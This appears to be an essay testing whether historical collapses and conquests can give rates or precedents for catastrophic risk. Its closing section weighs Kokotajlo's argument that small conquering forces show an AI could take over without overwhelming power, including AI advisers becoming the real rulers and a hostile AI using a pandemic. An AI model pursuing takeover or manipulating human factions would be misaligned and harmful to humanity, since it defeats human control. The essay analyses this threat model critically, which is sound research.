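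Gwinneth and colleagues' lake mud samples were spaced 50 to 100 years apart, so they could have missed even a 13-year drought, but they should have shown a dry spell lasting many decades. The team suspects that war, fallen dynasties and disrupted trade elsewhere caused Itzan's decline. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from a mud core. Some people stayed in the area afterwards.

Drought could kill on a large scale. Famines after failed maize harvests in colonial Yucatán reduced the Maya population by an estimated 20 to 50%, though epidemics and colonial rule made the famines worse. Specialists now widely accept that drought contributed to the earlier decline, but few expect one cause or one date to fit every city.

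The Maya decline took about two centuries and millions of Maya are alive today, so it is wrong to cite them as a civilisation that vanished overnight. The case is still good evidence that a network of cities can lose most of its people and institutions. If Gwinneth and colleagues are right about Itzan, it may be better evidence than before that trouble can spread through a connected system to places the original shock never reached.

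### How deadly was the Justinianic plague?

Plague appeared in Egypt in 541, during the reign of the emperor Justinian, and kept returning to the Mediterranean until about 750. Many historians have thought that it killed between a quarter and half of the region's people. Similar figures appear in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, which discusses AI alongside pandemics, solar flares and super-volcanoes. It gives a death rate of 20% in the Byzantine Empire for the first wave and 33 to 50% by the year 600. The 20% comes from extending an estimate for Constantinople to the whole empire, but the crowded capital was not representative of a mostly rural population.

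*The Justinianic Plague*, a 2019 paper by the historians Lee Mordechai and Merle Eisenberg with several colleagues, looked for the traces that tens of millions of deaths should have left. According to Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019), earlier scholars had generalised from a few vivid accounts. One ancient author put the deaths at 99.9% of the population, but hundreds of texts from the period never mention plague. Pollen showed no fall in farming that matched the outbreak. Group burials did not become more common, although they did during the Black Death eight centuries later. The team accepted that plague killed people across Eurasia but found no reason to believe that it killed tens of millions.

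The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). As the University of Cambridge reports, he thinks it crude to count how many texts mention plague, because authors wrote about different things. Procopius interrupted his military history to describe the horror in Constantinople, which Sarris considers more telling than the number of words he used. Sarris also points to laws in which Justinian tried to prop up the banks in March 542 and to control wages in 544, because workers were taking advantage of a labour shortage. The mint issued lighter coins in the same years. Geneticists have also found plague DNA in a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire, far from any Mediterranean port.

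Sarris's evidence makes it hard to call the plague "inconsequential", at least in the capital. It doesn't establish a death rate, because a government might panic whether 10% or 50% of people were dying. The pollen evidence is also less decisive than it first seems. The Black Death killed a huge share of Europeans, yet pollen from that period shows farmland contracting sharply in some regions and holding steady or expanding in others. The sixth-century plague could have been just as patchy, in which case researchers would need many well-dated sites before they could say anything about the total death toll.

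Newer finds have strengthened the case for severe local plague outbreaks. At Jerash in Jordan, excavators had found the remains of about 230 people in the chambers of a disused racetrack. Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*, recovered plague DNA from the teeth of five of them. The bacteria were nearly identical, as expected in a single fast outbreak. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at an Elusive Ancient Plague* (2026), later work by the same team indicates that the burials took place within a span of days or weeks.

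So at least one city, Jerash, did have a plague pit of the kind the sceptics had found no sign of. But the grave dates from roughly 550 to 660, which probably makes it evidence of a later wave. It also can't show what proportion of the city's population died, let alone the empire's. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* puts high estimates at 15 to 100 million deaths, and a range that wide shows how little anyone has been able to measure.

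A forecaster who wants a historical death rate for pandemics should therefore use a wide range for the Justinianic Plague, or use the Black Death instead. The plague also can't have caused the fall of the western Roman empire, despite the popular link between them. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, 65 years before the plague arrived, and the eastern empire survived until 1453. Plague may have weakened Justinian's later attempt to recover the west.

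### When does change count as collapse?

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. According to Savage Minds, the specialists who criticised Diamond in *Questioning Collapse* (2009) object to the words "collapse", "succeed" and "choose" in his title. They say that whether a society succeeded depends on how long one waits before judging it. They also argue that societies don't choose as a person does, because different groups decide for their own reasons and may produce a result that none of them wanted.

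The objection to the word "choose" matters most to anyone drawing lessons from Diamond. Better information might have saved a society that fell because its leaders decided badly, but it might not have helped if the collapse came from thousands of people each doing something sensible.

Diamond replied that a great loss of people and institutions deserves the word "collapse" even if survivors later rebuild. McAnany and colleagues accuse him of confusing profound social change with biological extinction. Both sides have a point. In arguments about AI, the Maya case is relevant to the fear that institutions will fail, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that everybody dies.

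The factual corrections in this dispute sometimes leave much of Diamond's point intact. He wrote that the people of Chaco Canyon, in New Mexico, had cut down the local forest. McAnany and colleagues answer that the canyon only ever had scattered scrub and that builders brought their timber in from outside. But they add that the builders exhausted the nearby forests and had to go farther and farther for timber.

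Historians have also argued for decades over whether "collapse" is the right word for the end of the western Roman empire. In the traditional account, barbarian invaders destroyed the empire in the fifth century and brought on a dark age. From the 1970s, many scholars followed the historian Peter Brown and described a transformation instead. They stressed the growth of Christianity, the survival of Roman law and the deals under which barbarian kings took over Roman provinces and kept many Roman officials.

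In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, the archaeologist Ward-Perkins objected that this leaves out how people lived. Under the empire, factories and merchants supplied ordinary households with cheap, well-made goods. *The end of the world as they knew it*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, describes kilns in southern France that fired 30,000 pots at a time, and a hill in Rome made of the remains of about 53 million oil jars. Even Italian peasants often had houses with mortared stone walls and tiled roofs. Archaeologists can find few houses from the seventh century, and most of those were wooden and thatched. Good pottery and small change became scarce in much of the west and almost disappeared in Britain.

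Archaeologists can date and count pots and tiles, so this is strong evidence that the western economy became much simpler, but weaker evidence that everyone was worse off. Skeletons from several regions, including Italy, suggest that people grew taller after the empire ended, perhaps because they ate more meat and lived in less crowded places. Most historians can now accept that Roman culture survived the loss of Roman production. A writer can safely cite Rome to show that an advanced economy can go backwards for centuries, as long as they don't also claim that civilisation ended in 476.

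The story of Ottoman decline has fared much worse among specialists. In the older account, the empire decayed for more than 350 years, from the death of Suleiman the Magnificent in 1566 until its abolition in 1922. That account relied heavily on Ottoman officials who complained that their own age was worse than an earlier one. Historians who have since studied the tax and court records mostly describe a state that changed how it raised money and shared power, and that still conquered Crete in 1669. Miller uses the Janissaries, the sultan's slave soldiers, as another warning about hired power. They did revolt, but some historians now see their revolts as a check on the sultan, so whether the revolts count as a disaster depends partly on whether one sides with him.

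### Do revisionists have biases of their own?

Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies collapse, called Diamond "a man with a message", according to Discover. Diamond similarly accused his critics of preferring a positive message about human behaviour to the facts. His accusation has some merit. Several contributors to *Questioning Collapse* want to show that colonisers, not the victims, destroyed indigenous societies. One of them, Michael Wilcox, argues that stories of vanished peoples help to dispossess their living descendants. This moral concern is reasonable, but it also gives a scholar a reason to hope that the evidence shows survival.

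In *Jared Diamond* (2010), the archaeologist who writes the blog Publishing Archaeology found serious errors and omissions in Diamond's work but admired how he applied one clear model to many cases. The archaeologist also wished to be able to write such a broad comparison for the general public. The reviewer at Savage Minds found *Questioning Collapse* persuasive and disclosed that he worked in the same department as Terry Hunt, one of its contributors.

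Scholars of Rome make the same accusations against each other. World Archaeology's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, a sympathetic review of Ward-Perkins, suggests that a European research project called "The Transformation of the Roman World" leaned towards a story in which barbarians and Romans blended peacefully. Ward-Perkins has a message too, since he ends his book by warning modern readers against complacency. Eisenberg (2024) observes that climate and disease were marginal explanations for Rome's end until recently, and became far more common as people began to worry about global warming and new epidemics. Sarris, on the other side of the plague debate, complains that some historians are deeply hostile to the idea that disease shapes societies at all.

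None of these motives shows that anyone is wrong. It is more useful to ask what each method could have detected. Revisionists often report finding no sign of a disaster, but that means little if their method would have missed one. Widely spaced lake samples can miss a short drought, and a handful of pollen sites can miss a patchy epidemic. Scholars who defend the disaster accounts risk exaggerating the damage, because they tend to rely on witnesses who wrote about the worst places at the worst moments.

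Scholars sometimes revise a story back towards collapse, partly because each generation corrects the one before. Ward-Perkins revived the case for material decline after thirty years in which historians had emphasised transformation. The grave at Jerash made it harder to believe that the plague was mild. The clearest reversal is in Britain. After 1945 many archaeologists distrusted stories of migrating peoples, partly because the Nazis had used such stories to justify conquest. They had good reason to be wary, and they were right that a simple story of invasion didn't fit the finds, but they also denied a mass migration that had happened.

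## Can past collapses be counted to give a rate?

One false story barely changes a rate based on hundreds of cases, so a long list seems more reliable than a handful of famous collapses. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, compiled such a list partly because he distrusted the usual examples. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's November 2025 feature in Noema magazine, reports Kemp's complaint that writers on collapse rely on a few emotive cases, often islands, that are very unlike the modern world.

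But a long list does not protect against a bad rule for choosing or recording cases, because the rule affects every entry.

### How do researchers build such a list?

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a dataset of more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. Kemp and an assistant merged three older surveys of empires, an encyclopedia of empires, a database of states since 1815, and Seshat, a large databank of past societies that archaeologists and historians maintain. They then removed duplicates and added 22 states from other literature.

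Kemp counts states because nobody agrees on when a "civilisation" or a "society" begins and ends. He defines a state as central institutions that use force to tax and govern the people of a territory. To be counted, a state also had to rule more than one city and be able to function without a charismatic leader. The choice of unit greatly affects the count, since China is one civilisation but each of its dynasties that fell counts as a separate ending.

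Collapses are also hard to date. Kemp uses 1177 BC for the fall of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, though the fall took decades. Where experts disagree, he records both the earliest and the latest credible date, which can be far apart. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the example of the Byzantine Empire, which ended either in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople and divided the empire, or in 1453, when the Ottomans captured the city.

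The endings vary even more. Some states in MOROS lost their government, economy and much of their population. Others only changed form, as Rome did when the Republic became an empire, or got a new ruling family after a coup. Kemp has marked the Chinese dynasties that fell to coups or internal warlords, but the dates don't measure how bad an ending was. He writes that separating real collapses from changes in the elite would make the dataset far more useful.

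Finally, the largest list of dead states is incomplete. Kemp left out 30 cases, including Rapa Nui and the Maya, because he could not tell whether they were states or when they began and ended. Those two are among the most famous collapse stories. Leaving such cases out is better than guessing, but it biases the list towards states that left good records, which may have lasted longer or ended differently.

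### How much does the definition of an ending matter?

Suppose, as an invented example, that a list covers 12,000 state-years, where a state-year is one state existing for one year. Sixty states that each lasted 200 years would give that total. Dividing the number of endings by 12,000 gives the yearly rate *r*. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a state ends within a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)^100.

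| What counts as an ending | Endings | Yearly rate | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of government, economy and population together | 20 | 0.17% | 15% |
| The above, plus conquest and break-up | 60 | 0.5% | 39% |
| The above, plus coups and changes of dynasty | 150 | 1.25% | 72% |

All three rows describe the same history. If historians removed one false story from the 20 worst cases, the chance over a century would fall by less than one percentage point. Random variation matters more with only 20 events, but it would only widen the 15% estimate to a range of roughly 10% to 23%. Changing the definition raises the estimate to 72%. Adding more states to the list would narrow the range but wouldn't help anyone choose a row.

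The real figures have the same problem. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and the average for empires larger than a million square kilometres at 155. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, an article by Kemp and his co-authors in the Bangladesh Post, gives an average of about 201 years from a separate database of historical crises. At a constant risk, an average of 326 years means about a 26% chance of ending in any century, and 201 years means about 39%. The two databases cover different polities, so both figures could be right.

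States also fall together. The Bronze Age empires, which relied on one another for goods such as tin, fell within about a century of one another. A list may count them as half a dozen endings, but they are closer to one event, so 440 states provide less evidence than 440 independent cases would.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

The calculation above assumes that a state is as likely to end in its tenth year as in its three-hundredth. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found the same. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, tested this on 324 states from MOROS that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and again on 291 polities from Seshat.

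Researchers have studied the lifespans of states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If the risk never changes, the same proportion of the remaining states ends each year, so very short lifespans should be the most common. If the risk rises with age, fewer states should end early. In people, the risk of dying doubles roughly every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

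States followed neither pattern. In both datasets the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed level, so a state that had lasted 400 years was in no more danger than one that had lasted 200. Resilience's phrase "a shelf life of about 200 years" is misleading, because 200 years is roughly the age at which the risk stops rising.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions might weaken states over time. They did not test these causes, since lifespans alone cannot show why a state ended. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that droughts and other shocks are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society. His explanation is plausible, but it comes from case studies rather than the lifespan data.

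The curve may also reflect survivorship bias. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that many states collapsed early and never entered the data. Archaeologists might find no trace of a state that fell after ten years, or historians might classify it as a revolt. England's republican Commonwealth lasted only eleven years. Seshat's coders mostly sampled one date per century, so they could miss a state that existed from 1110 to 1180.

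Wand built a model in which the risk never changes but short-lived states are hard to find. The number of states that researchers would record with a lifespan of *t* years is then proportional to

exp(−λₛt) × [1 − exp(−λₚt)]

The first part describes a constant yearly risk, λₛ. The second is the chance that a state is included in the data, which rises from near zero towards one as lifespans get longer, at a speed set by λₚ. Multiplying the two gives few short lifespans, a peak and a long decline, much like the real data. The model has as many adjustable numbers as Scheffer and colleagues' own. It fitted MOROS about equally well and Seshat slightly worse.

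Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing result. But if the two models fit about equally well, we can't tell from the data whether young states were tougher or whether the weak ones vanished from the record. Modern evidence gives some reason to suspect that weak young states are missing. *Cliophysics*, a study of recent African polities, found that in some countries the risk of regime change was high at first, then fell, and later rose again. Regime change is a milder event than the end of a state, so the comparison is loose.

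Missing states would also make the rate too low. In the invented example, adding 40 forgotten states that lasted ten years each raises the number of endings in the middle row from 60 to 100 but adds only 400 state-years. A state's chance of ending within a century rises from 39% to more than 55%.

### The moralizing gods retraction

The best-known mistake with this kind of data concerned religion. Some scholars think that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers to cooperate, and so allowed large societies to form. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used Seshat to argue that the large societies came first. The data covered 414 societies in 30 regions, and the team scored each society's complexity from features such as population, territory and levels of government. In the 12 regions where they could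 compare the centuries before and after belief in such gods first appeared, complexity had grown faster before. The belief seemed to appear only once a society had about a million people. Nature published the paper, and newspapers around the world reported it.

In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the original paper's code. Seshat's coders had marked 490 of the 801 observations in the statistical tests (61%) as unknown or suspected unknown. The code changed all 490 to "no", which the original paper did not mention.

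The unknowns were mostly small societies without writing. Seshat's definition of a moralizing god required written evidence, so these societies appeared to have no such gods. In Hawai'i, for example, people probably believed in punishing spirits long before contact with Europeans, but the data show the belief starting only when Europeans arrived and recorded it. Across the 12 regions, Seshat contained only one known "no" from before moralizing gods first appeared, and it was for the middle Yellow River valley in China.

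Conquest also distorted the data, because a region taken over by an empire was assigned the empire's population and religion at about the same time. In the data, the Deccan in India, the Kachi Plain in Pakistan and Sogdiana in Central Asia each go from a few thousand people to 18–22 million within a century, just before their moralizing gods supposedly arrived.

When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown values, the result reversed and the gods came before the growth in complexity. The result also reversed when they moved each first appearance of the gods back by one century, the smallest step in the data. When they dropped the six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the religion, they found no clear difference between growth in complexity before and after the gods appeared.

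The critics' reanalysis established that the coding rule had produced the million-person threshold, but it can't establish that the gods came first. They report a correlation of 0.97 between "unknown" and "no" in the original analysis, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 observations not coded as unknown were recorded absences. Without the unknowns, nearly every remaining society has moralizing gods, so there is little to compare. Several of the critics disclosed that they also worked on another database of religious history.

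One of the original authors replied within days of the critique's first appearance in 2019. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* disputed that the critics had corrected anything. The team nevertheless retracted the original paper in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened the conclusions. The team then expanded the data, corrected the coding and, in June 2022, published *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which says the corrections do not significantly change the main findings.

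They may be right about the order of events. But the retracted paper could not have shown it, even with hundreds of societies, because most of the absences it recorded were only gaps in the evidence. Anyone coding collapses could make the same mistake by treating a lack of famine reports as proof that nobody starved, or by assuming that a city without later inscriptions had no later inhabitants.

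### What does Kemp conclude from his data?

*Goliath's Curse* covers much more than lifespans. Kemp dislikes the word "civilisation" for systems that relied on slavery and war, so he calls them Goliaths. He defines a Goliath as a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In his account, Goliaths arise where rulers can seize and store resources such as grain, a few people can monopolise the best weapons, and geography makes it hard to leave.

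The same hierarchies later bring Goliaths down. Jehn (2025) describes the process in *The people's history of collapse*, a sympathetic review. Institutions that extract wealth from the population make a society unequal. Inequality encourages corruption and fights among elites, which weaken the state until a shock such as a drought or an invasion ends it. Kemp uses "societal collapse" only for a fairly rapid and lasting loss of government, economy and population together, and says that most states did not end that way.

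MOROS can't test this explanation because it records dates, not causes. Inequality is also so common among past states that finding it before a collapse proves little. A fair test would compare how long more and less unequal states lasted. Jehn mentions some evidence of that kind. More egalitarian early settlements tended to survive longer, Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects reigned longer, and societies with broader political participation coped better with disasters. This gives Kemp's explanation some support, but the length of an emperor's reign is different from the lifespan of a state, and the explanation allows almost anything to be the final trigger.

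Kemp also argues that collapse often helped ordinary people, who escaped taxes and slavery. Part of his evidence is that skeletons are taller after collapses, including Rome's. A reader of Jehn's review objected that disease rather than a greedy state may have kept Romans short, since their diet seems to have improved even as their height fell. Peace Magazine's article *Goliath’s Curse* (2026) calls the book a grand narrative and notes that, by Kemp's own account, 99.99% of the people from these millennia are missing from the historical record. This gap matters more for claims about how peasants fared than for the dates of states.

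Kemp thinks nearly all countries now belong to one global Goliath, whose collapse would be far worse than earlier ones. Past collapses were regional, and many survivors could live off the land. People today depend on worldwide supply chains, and a breakdown could involve nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. He includes AI among the dangers and cites the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders warned of human extinction. In an interview reproduced in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames such threats on a few rich, secretive groups competing for profit and power. He considers work on controllable AI useful but short-sighted if nothing is done about arms races in general.

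A list of regional states can't supply the rate at which global systems fail, because there has been only one global system and it has not yet collapsed. Kemp's warning itself depends on the present being unlike the past in this way. His history is better read as evidence about causes. A commentary in Scoop goes too far in objecting to drawing any lessons about humanity's future from past societies, since rivalry and corruption have not gone away and a mechanism that operated in Rome may operate now. Scheffer makes this point more cautiously in a release from the University of Exeter, saying that modern societies can't expect to be immune. But whether an arms race in AI will end badly depends on facts about AI and the companies building it, which MOROS does not contain.

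### Is the end of a state the right event to count?

Past collapses can give a useful rate for some questions. To estimate whether a particular government will still exist in a hundred years, someone could reasonably start from the lifespans of earlier states, allowing for how much the modern world differs. Jehn observes that hardly any state has collapsed for good since the colonial era, partly because other countries step in, so even for this question the premodern rate may be too high.

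Human extinction is a different event from the end of a state. Most of a state's people usually survived its end, and they or their neighbours formed another one. Kemp's example of a terminal collapse is Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis that people abandoned within about two centuries of its peak, but much of its wider culture lived on in other Native American communities. The list could not include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

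Permanent loss of control is slightly closer to what happened to conquered states, whose people often survived but lost their say in how they were governed. MOROS does not classify endings by who took over or how long they stayed. The conquerors were also human, and later generations could rebel against them, marry into their families or outlast them. Many colonised countries regained independence after a century or two.

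A forecaster could still calculate an extinction risk from these data, but it would reflect only the number of endings on the list, because no premodern state could have wiped out humanity even by trying. With 400 endings and no extinctions, the formula that Freitas-Groff used for threatening inventions gives about a 0.1% chance that the next ending kills everybody.

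## Are past conquests and extinctions precedents for an AI takeover?

Kemp's dates for the ends of states don't record how small the winning side was or what happened to the losers. Writers who worry about an AI takeover therefore look at individual conquests, and at the animals and other human species that disappeared as ours spread.

Kokotajlo's essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque argues against what he calls the China argument. According to that argument, China is far more capable than any one person but can't take over the world, so an AI would need to be vastly more capable than any person to do so. He attributes the more general view, that a takeover needs more power than the rest of the world combined, to the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, an AI could get that much power only by starting with the resources of a major country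 or by outgrowing everyone else for a while.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to technology and to what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. Cortés and Pizarro had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their enemies could still kill armoured men, and powder ran out. Afonso's enemies had weapons much like his own. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, so he infers that cunning mattered too. The conquerors had experience that their opponents lacked. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa.

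He concludes that an AI could take over without god-like technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. A human faction with AI advisers could defeat one without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

### Did disease do the work?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, was one of the readers who credited disease with the Spaniards' success. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90 to 95% of the native population of the Americas. In Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. Barnett therefore thought the conquests were poor evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take over, and better evidence that a hostile AI might use a pandemic.

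Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that his point would hold even if disease cost a society 90% of its strength. If a small force could conquer a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease, it could still conquer one 1,000 times its size without it. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because commanders die, crops go unharvested and the survivors can't coordinate. Another reader interpreted this as a loss of 99.9% or more. A 99.9% loss would reduce the ratio from 10,000 to 10.

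Neither of them had evidence about how power declines as population falls. Three histories led Kokotajlo to withdraw his caveat about times of chaos. One was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, apparently the joint edition of two books that William Prescott published in the 1840s. Prescott relied heavily on the conquerors' own accounts, which recent historians trust much less than he did. Kokotajlo deserves credit for checking his argument, but he checked it partly against an account that specialists have since revised.

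The dates settle some of the dispute. Cortés reached the coast near Veracruz in April 1519 and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, that November (Hassig 2016, *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*). Smallpox reached the Valley of Mexico only in mid-October 1520, so it can't explain how he got in. But he had made no lasting conquest by then. The Aztecs had forced the Spaniards to flee the city on the night of 30 June 1520, and more than 860 Spaniards died while fewer than 500 escaped. The Spanish victory came after the epidemic.

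That sequence favours Barnett, though less than it first seems to. Smallpox killed the new Aztec king, Cuitlahua, but it also killed Maxixcatl, the Spaniards' main supporter among the rulers of Tlaxcala, their most important ally. Hassig puts the death toll in central Mexico at about 40% within a year, but McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reports that the historian Francis Brooks considered the 1520 outbreak mild. The losses of 90% or more accumulated over many decades and several epidemics. Some of those later deaths may also have resulted from conquest. The historian David Jones points out that hunger, exhaustion and stress under colonial rule could have weakened people's resistance to disease.

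### Who conquered Mexico?

A 40% loss would reduce an army by a factor of less than two, but counting the native allies makes a far bigger difference. In the final siege of Tenochtitlan, each of three armies had about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native soldiers. The Spaniards made up at most 1% of the attackers, so the force that took the city was about a hundred times larger than the one in Kokotajlo's comparison.

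The historian Matthew Restall has done the most to put the Spaniards' native allies at the centre of the story. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. Tlaxcala was not the only ally, and *La nobleza indígena de México ante la conquista española* (De Rojas, 2007) presents evidence of much wider native participation.

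Kokotajlo knew about Cortés's allies and attributed them to Spanish diplomacy. The meeting with the Tlaxcalans in September 1519 is a good test of that explanation. They fought Cortés for about three weeks. According to *Xicotencatl*, Hassig's article on the Tlaxcalan general who led the attack, the Spaniards were down to about 250 men, with ten wounded horses and little food. Cortés had asked for peace without success. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated him, and Hassig thinks the alliance was their idea.

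Tlaxcala had good reason to want an alliance with the Spanish, because it was slowly losing a long war against the Aztecs. Both sides used the same weapons and tactics, so neither could easily break the other's lines. Spanish crossbows, guns and small cannon could break them, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gaps. The Tlaxcalans had tens of thousands of men to send through.

Tlaxcala's decision to ally with Cortés also depended on local politics. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, and the two strongest were competing for control. The general, Xicotencatl the Younger, came from one of them and wanted to keep fighting. Maxixcatl ruled the other and wanted an alliance. Xicotencatl ignored four orders to stop and gave up only when other commanders withdrew their troops. If he had won the argument, Cortés's expedition would probably have failed.

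Specialists disagree about how much Cortés controlled after that. *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's 2018 book, describes Restall's view that Cortés controlled very little. On this account, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route and planned the massacre of nobles at Cholula, a city that had recently defected to the Aztecs. The Aztec emperor Montezuma then drew the Spaniards into his capital to add them to his collection of exotic creatures. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), Restall said that many supposed facts about Montezuma's meeting with Cortés were invented. He also thinks Cortés showed little talent before Mexico and was incompetent in his later expeditions to Honduras and California.

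Restall probably goes too far about Montezuma. The idea that Montezuma was collecting Spaniards would explain his hospitality, but there is little direct evidence of his motives. Hassig also suspects that the Tlaxcalans were behind the massacre at Cholula, but he accepts that Cortés seized Montezuma within a week and ruled through him for months. He considers Spanish weapons important too. Near the end of the siege, the Aztecs were still beating the allied armies. The attackers dressed Spaniards with guns as native soldiers and hid them among the native troops to lure the Aztecs forward and break their formation.

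Technology therefore holds up better than cunning, the other cause Kokotajlo gives. It may have mattered more than he allowed. One of his readers quoted a military historian who thinks that horses, metal weapons, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations put native armies thousands of years behind. If that is right, the conquest of Mexico is poor evidence of what a force with only a moderate advantage could do.

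Kokotajlo also says the conquerors more or less completed their conquests without support from home. Cortés began by defying his governor, but he needed supplies from the Spanish Caribbean. He absorbed most of an army that the governor sent to arrest him. Before the siege, new arrivals more than doubled his force and brought gunpowder and weapons to replace those he had lost. Hassig thinks Cortés hurried the assault because the hurricane season would soon stop the ships, a risk he hid from his allies.

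The Tlaxcalans expected to end the war as the dominant power. After the rout of 1520 they demanded more for their help, including lordship over three neighbouring cities. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that powerful cities in central Mexico usually taxed the places they defeated and left local politics and religion alone, so the allies had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. The Crown soon took the government away from Cortés. Tlaxcala negotiated some self-government for the rest of the century, but Spain ruled Mexico for three hundred years, which it could do because it kept sending officials, soldiers and settlers.

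### How lucky was Pizarro?

Pizarro reached Peru just after a civil war. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac had died in an epidemic in the 1520s, and two of his sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, had fought over the succession. Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro captured him at Cajamarca in November 1532.

PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* gives the usual explanation, that smallpox had spread south ahead of the Spaniards. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) cites this as a well-documented case of European disease arriving before Europeans. But in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2013), McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez question whether smallpox killed the Inca emperor. In 1894 the Peruvian historian Pablo Patrón had already proposed bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes that sandflies spread.

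If Patrón was right, Europeans did nothing to cause the war, and Pizarro happened to arrive at a good time. If smallpox led to the war, Europeans caused it by accident. Either way, Pizarro found a divided empire where Huascar's supporters and recently conquered peoples were willing to help him. Kokotajlo answers that civil wars are common, which is true, but an invader still has to arrive during one or just after it. The conquest also took longer than the capture of Atahualpa suggests. A large Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived at Vilcabamba until 1572.

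### Were there few failures?

Kokotajlo considers whether he picked only successful conquests and decides that he didn't. He says they were not a few successes among many failed attempts. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean to try to conquer. But several well-known expeditions of the same period failed.

| Expedition | Europeans (approximate) | Outcome |
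|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | About half died, most of them after one battle with the Maya |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 450, then reinforcements | Tenochtitlan fell |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | 400 at first | Two attempts failed |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 marched inland | Four reached Mexico, eight years later |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168, then reinforcements | Captured the emperor and occupied Cuzco |
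| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | De Soto and about half his men died, and the rest left |
| Afonso, Aden, 1513 | Over 1,000 | His ladders broke during the assault and he withdrew |

These seven expeditions aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do show that Kokotajlo was wrong about the failures. They also count against his idea that experience made the difference, because experienced leaders failed too. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and tried the same tactic of seizing local rulers. Pánfilo de Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba and had led the army that Cortés absorbed in 1520.

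Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that North America had no great empire to take over, but that would change his conclusion. The Spaniards did best against centralised empires with a ruler to capture and resentful subjects to recruit. In Yucatán, where many small Maya states held power, Montejo's son didn't secure the north until the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. A society's vulnerability depended partly on how it was organised, which the ratio of invaders to inhabitants doesn't measure.

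Afonso's record is mixed too. He took Goa, lost it within months and took it again. His captains deserted him at Hormuz in 1508, and he had to come back seven years later. He failed to take Aden, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea, and by mid-century Muslim merchants were again sending large amounts of spice through it. Barnett's objection that Afonso captured only trading ports understates what he achieved, because Malacca was a powerful city-state with a far larger army than his. But he never controlled all the trade of the Indian Ocean, let alone the land around it.

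### What the conquests can still support

Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs supports a narrower version of Kokotajlo's existence proof. A small group with a scarce military advantage can tip a war between much larger powers, and the people who invited it in can end up under foreign rule. So a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. But by the summer of 1521, the coalition around Cortés was probably stronger than the Aztecs and their remaining allies. The conquest is therefore much better evidence that someone who starts out weak can assemble a dominant coalition than that anyone can win without one.

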